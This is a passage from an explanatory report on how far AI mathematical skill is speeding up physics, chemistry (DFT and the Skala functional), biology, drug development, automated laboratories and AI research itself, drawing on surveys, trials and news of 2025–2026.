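Physicists have nevertheless changed how they work. Kagan-Kans interviewed Raju and half a dozen other theorists, who said calculations had become much faster. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had contributed one of the faulty solutions to Raju's test, now runs AI agents around the clock. He has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him a free subscription. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude took ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, whose calculations had taken him a year and filled 500 handwritten pages. Raju does not plan a second version of his test because he thinks AI has reached the human limit on well-defined calculations.

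More calculation has not yet led to a recognised breakthrough. Guokr's Chinese article *数学已被 AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that the number of papers on high-energy theory in the first ten months of 2026 was about 30% higher than a year earlier. Woit attributes a similar rise to language models but had not heard of many significant new results from it. One reason may be that checking takes time. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes an experiment in which a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft together. They finished within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

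Physicists also want something different from an answer than mathematicians do. Guokr mentions a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei. The proof passed review, but physicists saw it as confirming what they had already assumed. In mathematics, a proof of something that everyone believes can be the event of the century, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In quantum gravity, researchers have used Astra to develop new proposals, but they have no experiment that could test them and no equivalent of Lean to check them. Musser's *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left* reports a more ordinary reason for slow progress in physics outside theory. The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that some experiments take 10 or 20 years to plan and carry out.

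John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he thinks interesting physics starts earlier, when someone meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it. He thinks it is not yet clear whether AI can do research from start to finish.

Guokr puts physics about six to 12 months behind mathematics. Hilton considers a much longer delay, of two to five years or more, plausible for most other work, but he had grouped theoretical physics with mathematics as one of the formal sciences that would change first. Tenev and Achim, who expect mathematical skill to carry over to science, would also have predicted rapid progress in theoretical physics. The field is so close to mathematics that its progress can't settle their disagreement with Hilton.

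## Whether better mathematics can replace experiments with computation

Leading models can now do almost any physics calculation that a person can state exactly. To replace experiments, the calculations must also be accurate enough for a scientist to skip the measurement and use little enough computing power to be worth running. Chemistry is a good test because, as Dirac said, physicists already know its laws.

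### What it costs to solve for the electrons

The Schrödinger equation gives a molecule's energy, and differences in energy determine whether a reaction will happen or a drug will bind to its target. The equation's solution, the wavefunction, depends on three coordinates for every electron. A table of the wavefunction with ten values per coordinate needs 10^(3N) numbers for N electrons. That is 10^30 numbers for water, which has 10 electrons, and 10^126 for benzene, which has 42. The figure for benzene is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron makes the table 1,000 times longer, so a computer with 1,000 times the memory could handle only one more electron.

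Chemists avoid the table by giving up some detail. In the simplest approximation, each electron responds only to the average position of the others. Ten electrons then need ten small tables of 10^3 numbers each, or 10,000 numbers. This leaves out how electrons avoid one another from moment to moment, which typically accounts for about 1% of the total energy but is enough to ruin predictions about reactions. More accurate methods add corrections for pairs and triples of electrons. The computing time for the usual standard, CCSD(T), grows as N^7, where N is the size of the molecule, so a molecule twice as large takes 2^7 = 128 times as long.

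Density functional theory (DFT) uses only the electron density, which is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. Describing the density on the same grid takes 10^3 numbers, however many electrons the molecule has. DFT would be exact if chemists knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation functional. They don't, so they use approximations, and the computing time for the faster ones grows as N^3. Suppose a calculation on a small molecule takes an hour with either method.

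| Size of the molecule | Method costing N^3 | Method costing N^7 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 8 hours | 5 days |
| Four times as large | 64 hours | Nearly 2 years |
| Ten times as large | 6 weeks | Over 1,100 years |

The faster method, density functional theory, is often too inaccurate to replace a measurement. Chemists want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), because an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted reaction speed at room temperature about fivefold. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang et al., 2025) reports that chemists have hundreds of approximate functionals to choose from and often need experimental results to decide which one to trust.

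### A functional learned from other calculations

Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing formula. Skala has about 385,000 parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. The training data were about 400,000 energy differences, mostly for small molecules, which chemists had computed with demanding wavefunction methods instead of measuring them in a laboratory. In effect, the researchers used N^7 calculations for small molecules so that other chemists could get similar accuracy for larger ones with N^3 calculations.

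They tested Skala on a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, after removing from its training data any molecules of more than two atoms that also appeared in the test. Its weighted average error was 2.8 kcal/mol. The best widely used functional whose computation also scales as N^3 had an error of 5.6, and the best "hybrid" functional tested, which requires more computation, had 3.2. Another neural-network functional reached 2.5, but its developers had trained it on part of the test. Skala's average error in the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms was 0.92 kcal/mol, within the range chemists want, on 183 small molecules of a kind well represented in its training data.

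Skala does badly on some problems. For different arrangements of the 60 carbon atoms in a buckyball, its average error was 8.2 kcal/mol, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP, a functional from the 1990s. Skala still has trouble when approximate functionals make an electron repel itself. For compounds of transition metals, which include many industrial catalysts, it only matches established functionals.

The hardest cases are strongly correlated systems, in which no single arrangement of the electrons dominates. The usual reference methods fail there too, so Luise and colleagues can't compute accurate training data at scale. They expect that doing so will require scientific and computational advances. An AI system that is good at mathematics could be most useful here, because a better way to solve the equation for a few such systems would provide training data for a functional that works on many.

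A group outside Microsoft has tested Skala on crystals without retraining it, although its training data contained only molecules and atoms (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026, *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*). For the energies that hold together 13 forms of ice, the average error was 1.16 kilojoules per mole, or about 0.3 kcal/mol, relative to a more accurate kind of calculation. But on a standard test of crystal dimensions, Skala consistently underestimated the distances between atoms. The exact functional is the same for every substance, but Skala has learned only an approximation to it from molecules and atoms.

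Skala draws on theorems as well as data. Luise and colleagues built in several proven properties of the exact functional, including the Lieb–Oxford bound, which limits how low this part of the energy can go. They did not build in another property, that electrons move faster when they avoid one another. The network mostly violated this property after training on one kind of data, but adding the rest of the data was enough to make it satisfy the property for the atoms they checked.

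Skala is therefore good evidence that calculation can replace some measurements, but weaker evidence that better mathematics is the way to do it. A more accurate functional also wouldn't eliminate laboratory work. Suppose a chemist screens 10,000 candidate materials for carbon capture, of which 100 work. If the calculation passes all 100 and 5% of the rest, 595 go to the laboratory. If a better functional passes only 1% of the rest, 199 do. The chemist makes two-thirds fewer materials, but still has to test those 199 to find the 100 that work.

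### What the hardness results leave open

An AI system is very unlikely to find a fast method that works for every molecule. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proved that an efficient way to compute the exact functional would also efficiently solve every problem in a class called QMA. QMA is the quantum version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and includes all of NP. The same method could find the best timetable for any school or break most of the codes that protect the internet. Few computer scientists believe such a method exists.

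A follow-up, *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013), showed that the problem remains NP-complete "in the worst case" even under a standard simplification that replaces the forces between electrons with an approximate potential. NP-complete problems are as hard as any problem in NP.

Proofs of worst-case hardness like these construct artificial systems of electrons whose lowest energy encodes the answer to a puzzle. A method could fail on all of these systems and still work for every molecule a chemist wants to make. Finding the shortest route through a list of towns is also hard in the worst case, but programs have found routes through tens of thousands of points and proved that no shorter one exists.

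There is also a physical reason to expect real molecules to be easier to simulate. If no quantum process could reach a system's lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, the real material wouldn't reach it either. It would get stuck in some other state, as glass does when it cools, and the chemist would want to know about that state instead. This argument applies better to quantum computers than to ordinary ones, which might still need centuries to simulate what a molecule does in an instant.

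The results make it unlikely that any theorem bounds a fast method's error for every molecule. A theorem could still bound the error for a limited family, such as hydrocarbons near their normal shape. Chemists could then skip measurements within that family, so finding such families is a promising job for an AI mathematician.

### Chaos and irreducible computation

Even with a perfect method of calculation, forecasting a system requires knowing where it starts. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.1234, the next values are 0.2468, 0.4936, 0.9872 and 0.9744. If the true starting value was 0.1235, the error of 0.0001 doubles at every step, and after 12 steps the forecast is about 0.45 when the true value is about 0.86. The forecast is then useless, although every calculation was exact. Measuring the start ten times more accurately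 extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

Systems in which small errors grow like this are chaotic, and the weather is one of them. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend it by about a week. The gain in the real atmosphere would be smaller, since errors in small features grow faster. Mathematics can help forecasters make better use of the measurements they have, but it can't supply the missing ones. Even in chaotic systems, though, mathematics can often predict averages. An engineer needs to know how much drag the eddies behind a wing cause on average, not where each eddy will be in a minute.

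Stephen Wolfram, who created the Mathematica software, argues that there is a limit even when scientists know both the law and the starting state. In Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?*, the usual examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule. Under one simple rule, a cell turns black if it or a neighbour is black. A single black cell grows into a row of 2n + 1 after n steps, so anyone can give the result after a million steps without running them. Rule 30 is almost as simple. The new colour of a cell depends on its own colour and its two neighbours', and starting from one black cell (1) it gives:

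```
0001000
0011100
0110010
1101111
```

Further down, the pattern looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps is to run all million. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result. He thinks such processes are common in nature and that AI can't avoid the problem, because an AI system is also a computation and can't systematically reach the result faster than another computation. His argument relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a broad hypothesis about nature and not a theorem.

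He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network predicted the simple parts of the patterns correctly but the complicated parts only roughly, and its errors grew as it went on. A much larger network might do better, so the experiment illustrates his argument without proving it.

One reply is that scientists can choose questions that do have shortcuts. Wolfram largely agrees. He says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, that scientists mostly work in them, and that AI could help find more. But he thinks we often can't choose the question. A doctor, for example, can't treat only the diseases that are easy to predict.

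Irreducibility is a weaker objection to replacing experiments with computation than it first appears, because someone who runs all million steps of Rule 30 on a computer still gets the answer without an experiment. Irreducibility is a reason to experiment only when the calculation is slower or more expensive than observing the real system. Molecules often do in a fraction of a second what may take a computer years to simulate, and protein folding seemed to be an example.

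### AlphaFold and measured structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Simulating the movement of every atom during folding takes an enormous amount of computation, but biologists usually want only the final shape. AlphaFold, a neural network, predicts this shape without simulating the folding. In Wolfram's terms, it found a pocket of reducibility in the problem.

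Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured shapes that biologists have added to since 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. Two positions along the chain that tend to mutate together are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. Both kinds of information come from observing living things, not from solving equations.

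Microsoft's team could compute its own training data because accurate calculations are feasible for small molecules. A protein with 1,000 atoms is a hundred times as large as a molecule with ten, so a method that scales as N^7 would need 10^14 times as much computing for a single energy. Finding the folded shape would require calculating a great many energies, which nobody had the computing power to do, so DeepMind needed the measurements.

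AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable where earlier experiments provide little guidance, as with proteins that have few known relatives or that change shape as they work. A field without a comparable archive of experimental results would have to build one first, or find a calculation accurate enough to replace it.

### What the 2026 theorems change in practice

If new theorems quickly replaced experiments, the Navier–Stokes result would be a likely place to see it, because engineers use the equations every day.

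To compute a flow, engineers use the Navier-Stokes equations to estimate how the velocity is changing at each point, move the fluid forward by a small time step, and repeat (Understanding AI, *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*). OpenAI proved that a solution can reach infinite speed under one specially designed force. An engineer learns nothing from that proof about the flow over a particular wing. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a highly contrived force, unlike anything in nature.

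Terence Tao of UCLA wrote a few days before the announcement that a blowup would be intellectually interesting but "would not radically transform" the modelling of weather or climate, because people already know well what fluid simulations can and can't do. Another reason, according to Florian Schaefer of New York University, is that the equations are themselves an approximation, and engineers use them only in conditions where the approximation is good (Kovac, 2026, *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*).

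Turbulence is hard for engineers to compute because it contains eddies of very different sizes. By a standard estimate, the number of grid points needed to capture all of them grows as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which rises with the size and speed of the object. At a Reynolds number of ten million, typical of an aircraft wing, that is about 6 × 10^15 points. Engineers therefore replace the smaller eddies with approximate formulas, which they adjust to match measurements. Chemists face a similar problem with DFT, where the law is also known but a practical calculation needs an approximation.

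A better approximation could make aircraft much faster and cheaper to develop. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, told Kovac that a new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and that about half of both goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because the software is so poor. By his figures, software good enough to replace all of that testing would save about five years and $15 billion per aircraft. His company would benefit if people believed this, and regulators would probably still insist on some tests. Still, this is a case where better mathematics could directly replace experiments, but the Navier–Stokes proof does not provide the approximation needed. Its methods might eventually help, though none of the engineers Kovac interviewed could say how.

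The Riemann hypothesis has less to do with experiments. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says that a proof would have no immediate practical applications and wouldn't change online banking or encryption. Peter Boyvalenkov, who directs the mathematics institute of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, told the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg that this is because everyone has long worked as if the hypothesis were true.

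Testing whether large numbers are prime is an example. If a generalised version of the hypothesis is true, as Alpöge says he has also proved, a test can establish for certain that a number with about 600 digits is prime by running about four million checks. Programmers have instead run a few dozen checks chosen at random. After 40 of them, the chance of accepting a number that isn't prime is less than one in 10^24. Programmers who were satisfied with that risk have no reason to switch to the longer test.

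Boyvalenkov thinks that AI is more likely to affect encryption by finding new algorithms, such as a faster way to split a number into its prime factors. A new algorithm changes what people can compute, but proving something they already assumed often doesn't. Counting the new methods that laboratories have adopted would therefore be a better measure of how far AI mathematics has replaced experiments than counting the famous problems solved.

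### Compressed sensing

A theorem can reduce the number of measurements needed, as in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, explains in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that patients used to lie still in the scanner for half an hour or more, which was almost impossible for children without sedation. A technique called compressed sensing lets the machine build an image from far fewer measurements.

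The idea works because pictures of bodies, unlike most possible images, don't look like static. Suppose a scanner has to find eight unknown numbers. In general it needs eight measurements, but if only one of the numbers is nonzero, two are enough. The first is the sum of all eight numbers, and the second is their sum after each is multiplied by its position. If the sums are 5 and 15, the nonzero number is 5 and its position is 15/5 = 3.

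A medical image has many more non-zero values, even after a program has rewritten it so that most values are close to zero. The obvious approach, searching the images that fit the measurements for the one with the fewest non-zero values, is also hard in the worst case. Minimising the sum of the absolute values instead is much faster. Geophysicists had used this method for decades without a full explanation of why it worked so well.

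In 2004 Emmanuel Candès, then at Caltech, tried a closely related method on a standard test image with most of the measurements missing. He expected a slightly better picture, but the method reconstructed the image perfectly. He then proved with Tao and Justin Romberg that if an image has n values and only k of them aren't zero, the fast method can almost always recover it exactly from a number of randomly chosen measurements proportional to k × ln(n). For a million values of which 10,000 aren't zero, k × ln(n) is about 138,000, so if the constant of proportionality were 1, the scanner could skip 86% of the measurements. David Donoho of Stanford reached similar results independently.

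| Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Asking whether a scanner can take fewer measurements | Choosing the question |
| Noticing that real images have few important values | Observation |
| Trying the fast method on a test image | Computer experiment |
| Proving when the method recovers the image exactly | Proof |
| Designing scan patterns that a real machine can follow | Engineering |
| Comparing the new scans with full ones in patients | Clinical testing |

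The theorem is a good example of the computation link working as its supporters hope. It showed that a problem hard in the worst case becomes easy under conditions engineers could approximately arrange, and it gave them an idea of how many measurements they needed. But the scanner still has to measure every patient, and the proof depends on an assumption about images that only observation could support.

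Manderscheid believes that current AI could have sped up the invention with people involved, but would probably not have known to ask the right questions. He offers no test of this. AI systems could plausibly have found the proof by late 2026 if someone had given them the exact statement, since they have solved harder problems. But the statement came from a surprising result on a test image, which Candès obtained because he was interested in slow scans. A faster proof would also have saved patients little time. Candès, Romberg and Tao published theirs in 2006, and American regulators cleared the first commercial MRI versions in 2017, after engineers adapted the scanners and doctors tried them on patients.

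## What happens in laboratories when analysis becomes cheap

With compressed sensing, engineering and testing took much longer than the proof. AI now makes it much easier to read papers, write code and analyse data in every experimental field, but it doesn't make cells grow faster. Scientists should already be getting results much sooner if analysis was holding these fields back, or collecting ideas faster than they can test them if experiments were.

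### A survey of working scientists

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million anonymised exchanges with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Fifteen of its 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, and the other three belong to MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. Google sells AI to scientists, so it gains if people believe that AI saves scientists time, but it has less reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks.

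According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, about 360,000 of the exchanges probably concerned real research. About 42% of those were about analysing data and building quantitative models. Scientists use the specialised models for different jobs. A biologist might use Gemini to write the program that cleans her data and AlphaFold to predict the shape of her protein, but she still does the experiment.

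About three-quarters of the scientists surveyed said AI saved them time, and the average saving was 6.9 hours a week. They put about a fifth of the saved time, or 1.4 hours, into experiments and data collection. Researchers in many fields already spent nearly eight hours a week on that work, so this would be an increase of roughly 17%.

| What the scientists reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They use some form of AI every day | 47% |
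| Their main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| They have more untested hypotheses than three years ago | 41% |
| Their main bottleneck is now physical experiments and data collection | 24% |
| AI encourages them to choose safer, more incremental projects | Nearly half |
| AI makes them more willing to try risky, unexplored topics | Under 30% |

A quarter of the scientists named physical experiments and data collection as the bottleneck, more than named anything else. Even in the physical sciences and engineering, the share rose only to 30%, so laboratory work is far from the only thing that limits research.

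Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. They also had to remember what their work was like two or three years earlier. A backlog can also grow for other reasons, such as a lost grant or the arrival of two students with plenty of ideas. Comparing heavy and light users of AI in the same field would help separate these causes.

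To illustrate the problem, Sina describes a research group that has ten promising ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 and the number of tests to ten, 90 ideas go untested, and whether the group discovers more depends on which ten it tests. If one idea in ten is right, testing ten at random gives one discovery a month on average, hardly more than the 0.8 before. If AI can also rank the ideas so that three of the ten the group tests are right, the group makes almost four times as many discoveries as before with only two more tests a month.

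So a backlog could mean that good ideas are being wasted, or that scientists have a good supply to choose from. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, says that his team did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. He suspects that many are worth considering, and expects AI to help decide which to test. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, told R&D World that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing them. But someone has to decide what criteria to use. It is hard to compare an easy experiment that would give a dull result with an expensive one that might start a new field, and the survey suggests that AI currently pulls scientists towards the easy one.

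Checking the output takes time too. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its work, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In mathematics, Lean can do some of this checking, but a biologist checking a model's prediction of what a protein does has to make the protein and test it. Google DeepMind, in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), had already identified how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

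### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many experiments also require manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners acquire it. They were studying the security risk that AI might enable untrained people to do dangerous biology, so they chose laboratory tasks that stand in for such work.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. That group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

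Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks. With so few successes, AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it to a quarter. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for these beginners, but not a moderate one.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also tended to get further before they failed. In an analysis added after the main one, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, but the range of plausible values included no benefit.

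Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Leading models had already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, so the trial is good evidence that such scores overstate what a beginner can achieve with a model's advice. The trial did not include the models of 2026, which may give better instructions, or experienced scientists, who already have the manual skill and might benefit more from a model's ideas than beginners do from its explanations.

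### The enzyme system in Anthropic's announcement

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the first result from a biology laboratory that Anthropic set up that year. Scientists have turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a tool for editing genes. The discovery of CRISPR began when researchers noticed an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could find such oddities systematically.

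The staff told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, little-studied reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents then worked for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They went through more than 200,000 genes and picked 20 leads, a job that would take an expert weeks or months. One agent found a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein.

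*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how the agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledged the enzyme itself was not new; the claimed discovery is the arrangement around it.

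People did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments showed that the repeats produce a series of separate short RNAs, as CRISPR repeats do. Anthropic formed the group in the spring and announced the result on 23 September, so these experiments took a few months at most. The experiments did not establish what the system does, but on the day of the announcement Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", while calling the finding preliminary. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the finding. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

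If ART turns out to be useful, the 21-hour search will probably have been a small part of the work. Japanese researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and others turned CRISPR into a programmable tool for cutting DNA only in 2012. Biologists now have much better instruments and know what to look for, so ART should not take 25 years, but they still have to work out its function by experiment.

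Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen challenged the claim that Claude had made the discovery independently. He says his group had studied the system for four years without publishing and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Claude might then have drawn on the group's work, but Anthropic denies that it did. Tristan Buckmaster raised a similar question about OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes result.

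If the agents worked independently, they found in a day something that specialists had considered worth years of study. Otherwise, the case is much weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology. Complete records of what the agents read and what Anthropic used to train the model could settle much of the dispute. Amodei has said that a team at Stanford University independently described a comparable but distinct system, so several groups were looking in the same area.

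### Treatments and clinical trials

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two systems that do more than search databases. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, found a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people. Each system took hours to do reading and data analysis that would take a team weeks or months. But FutureHouse scientists had to carry out Robin's experiments, which used cells in a dish and so can't show whether the treatment would preserve a patient's sight.

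Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug should block and to design the molecule. The company had a candidate drug after about 18 months. It published results from a trial in patients about four years later, in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Chemists had to make the molecules, and other researchers had to test them in animals and healthy volunteers before patients could take the drug.

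The 12-week trial had 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. This is encouraging, but each dose group had fewer than 20 patients, and regulators will want a larger and longer trial. Better software could have shortened the 18 months but would have had much less effect on the four years.

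Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has 17 candidate molecules under development, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. The number of candidates is a poor guide to how many will work. Historically, only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials has won approval. If AI-designed drugs succeeded twice as often, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, which could matter more than designing each molecule faster. It will take years of trial results to find out whether AI-designed drugs do succeed more often.

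### Noah Smith's case for a golden age

In October 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that the next few decades will probably be "an absolutely amazing time for human science". He gives most weight to the number of researchers. Universities can train more scientists, but the most able people tend to enter research first, so average ability falls as the workforce grows. Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that this has lowered it by 37% to 53%. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as companies run more of them, and each can take on a different question. They also don't need decades of training to reach the frontier of a field.

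Smith also expects AI to eliminate the delay between an experiment and a theory that explains it, or at least to cut it to a tenth. This is close to the computation link, because he bases it on AI's success in mathematics. But he also says that the theoretical part of the cycle is typically short. Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. If a project takes four years of experiments and one year of theory, making the theory ten times faster shortens the project from five years to 4.1.

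His argument is stronger where scientists already have more data than they can analyse. OpenAI had thousands of agents study a dataset on how disrupting different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. Each agent took one disruption, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's researchers estimated that people working through the disruptions one at a time would have needed months to a year. The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and added new leads, some about brain disease. The ART search also used DNA sequences that other people had collected. Such archives may contain years of discoveries that AI could make without new measurements.

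OpenAI describes its findings as helping to prioritise further experiments, so this work gives laboratories more experiments to run as well as a better order to run them in. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the clearest breakthroughs so far have tended to come in fields with strong data infrastructure rather than those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. That counts against the idea that better mathematics is the main way for AI to advance the sciences, though it may partly reflect how companies built the first generation of scientific AI.

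Smith says people may still have to supply some long-term conceptual thinking, but bets that this won't last much longer. MIT FutureTech is more reserved in *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), describing itself as "cautiously ambivalent" after listing forecasts by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei's prediction that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine will fit into five or ten years.

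### What automated laboratories can run

Smith's researchers would get through the backlog sooner if machines did the experiments. Adam, an early laboratory robot, tested hypotheses about yeast genes. A later system, Berkeley's A-Lab, makes inorganic powders. Its robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace and measure the product. In a run published in 2023, it tried to make 58 target materials in 17 days.

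Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, attributes that rate to the time materials need in the furnace, which can't be shortened. He contrasts this with Kosmos, an AI system that completes 200 runs in half a day because its experiments are computations. More furnaces would let a laboratory make more materials at once, but each material would still take just as long.

A-Lab also had trouble with analysis, the step that AI was supposed to make easy. Its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 materials. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones. A robot that works day and night can produce wrong conclusions as quickly as right ones if nobody checks how its measurements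 are interpreted. The models of 2026 may interpret them better.

The most ambitious recent plan is the DREAM Cloud Lab for proteins, for which the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026, according to Sina. Scientists anywhere will be able to describe what they want a protein to do. AI will design candidates, machines will make and test them, and the results will go back to the model for another round. The laboratory plans to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 205 a day at $67 of grant money each. That would be more than the number of measured structures AlphaFold 2 was trained on, though the new data will be of a different kind. If the plan succeeds, a field that lacks an archive could build a large one within a few years.

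Private investors are paying for laboratories too, including through the $300 million that Periodic Labs raised in September 2025 to build them. AI companies have a further motive. The Economist reports that they are running out of tests hard enough for their models and see scientific research as a way to improve the models. In preliminary work, Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and his colleagues found that training a model on protein-folding questions also improved its spatial, scientific and general reasoning. If that holds up, experimental data could make AI more capable in other fields by a route that doesn't start with mathematics.

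So far, machines can do only some kinds of experiment. James Zou of Stanford University, who builds AI systems that plan research, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly do certain chemistry experiments and can be prohibitively expensive. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots that handle real materials can also cause accidents that software can't. Anthropic has tried connecting Claude to robotic arms and liquid-dispensing machines, Sina reports, and Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment with suitable safeguards. In September, the company still relied on human scientists for every experiment on ART.

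## Whether mathematical ability speeds up AI research

AI researchers run experiments too, but mostly on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow or a furnace to heat. That could make AI research easier to speed up than the laboratory sciences.

Mathematical ability leads to better algorithms or a better theory of how neural networks learn, either of which makes training cheaper. Companies then spend the savings on a stronger model, which does better in other fields and at finding the next algorithm.

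A mathematical advance can lead to only a small improvement in AI. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the cost of training by 10%. A company can then do about 11% more training for the same money, which is little compared with the several-fold increases that usually separate one generation of models from the next. For mathematical ability to speed up AI research substantially, it would therefore have to produce many such improvements in quick succession.

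### The reply to Hilton

Hilton's forecast that other work would lag behind mathematics left out the effects of AI on AI research. In the comments on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, someone who was probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research replied that the forecast might depend heavily on this exclusion. Greenblatt has since made much the same argument under his own name.

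The commenter expected AI research to speed up substantially if an AI system were far better than people at every task that is easy to check. Such a system could do a lot of the coding and some small research tasks, and what it learned might carry over to the rest of the research. He guessed that automating all research engineering would make AI progress perhaps three times as fast, but noted that such automation also requires some skills that are hard to check.

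If Hilton's delay of two to five years consisted only of waiting for better AI, tripling the pace of AI progress would cut it to 8 to 20 months. But if collecting data from real businesses took three of the five years, only the other two would shrink, and the delay would still be three years and eight months.

The commenter still found Hilton's scenario plausible, and more so if it described AI that couldn't yet fully automate AI research. He didn't claim that the delay would disappear. A response that appears to be Hilton's concedes that AI research "might be a different story" but doesn't discuss it further.

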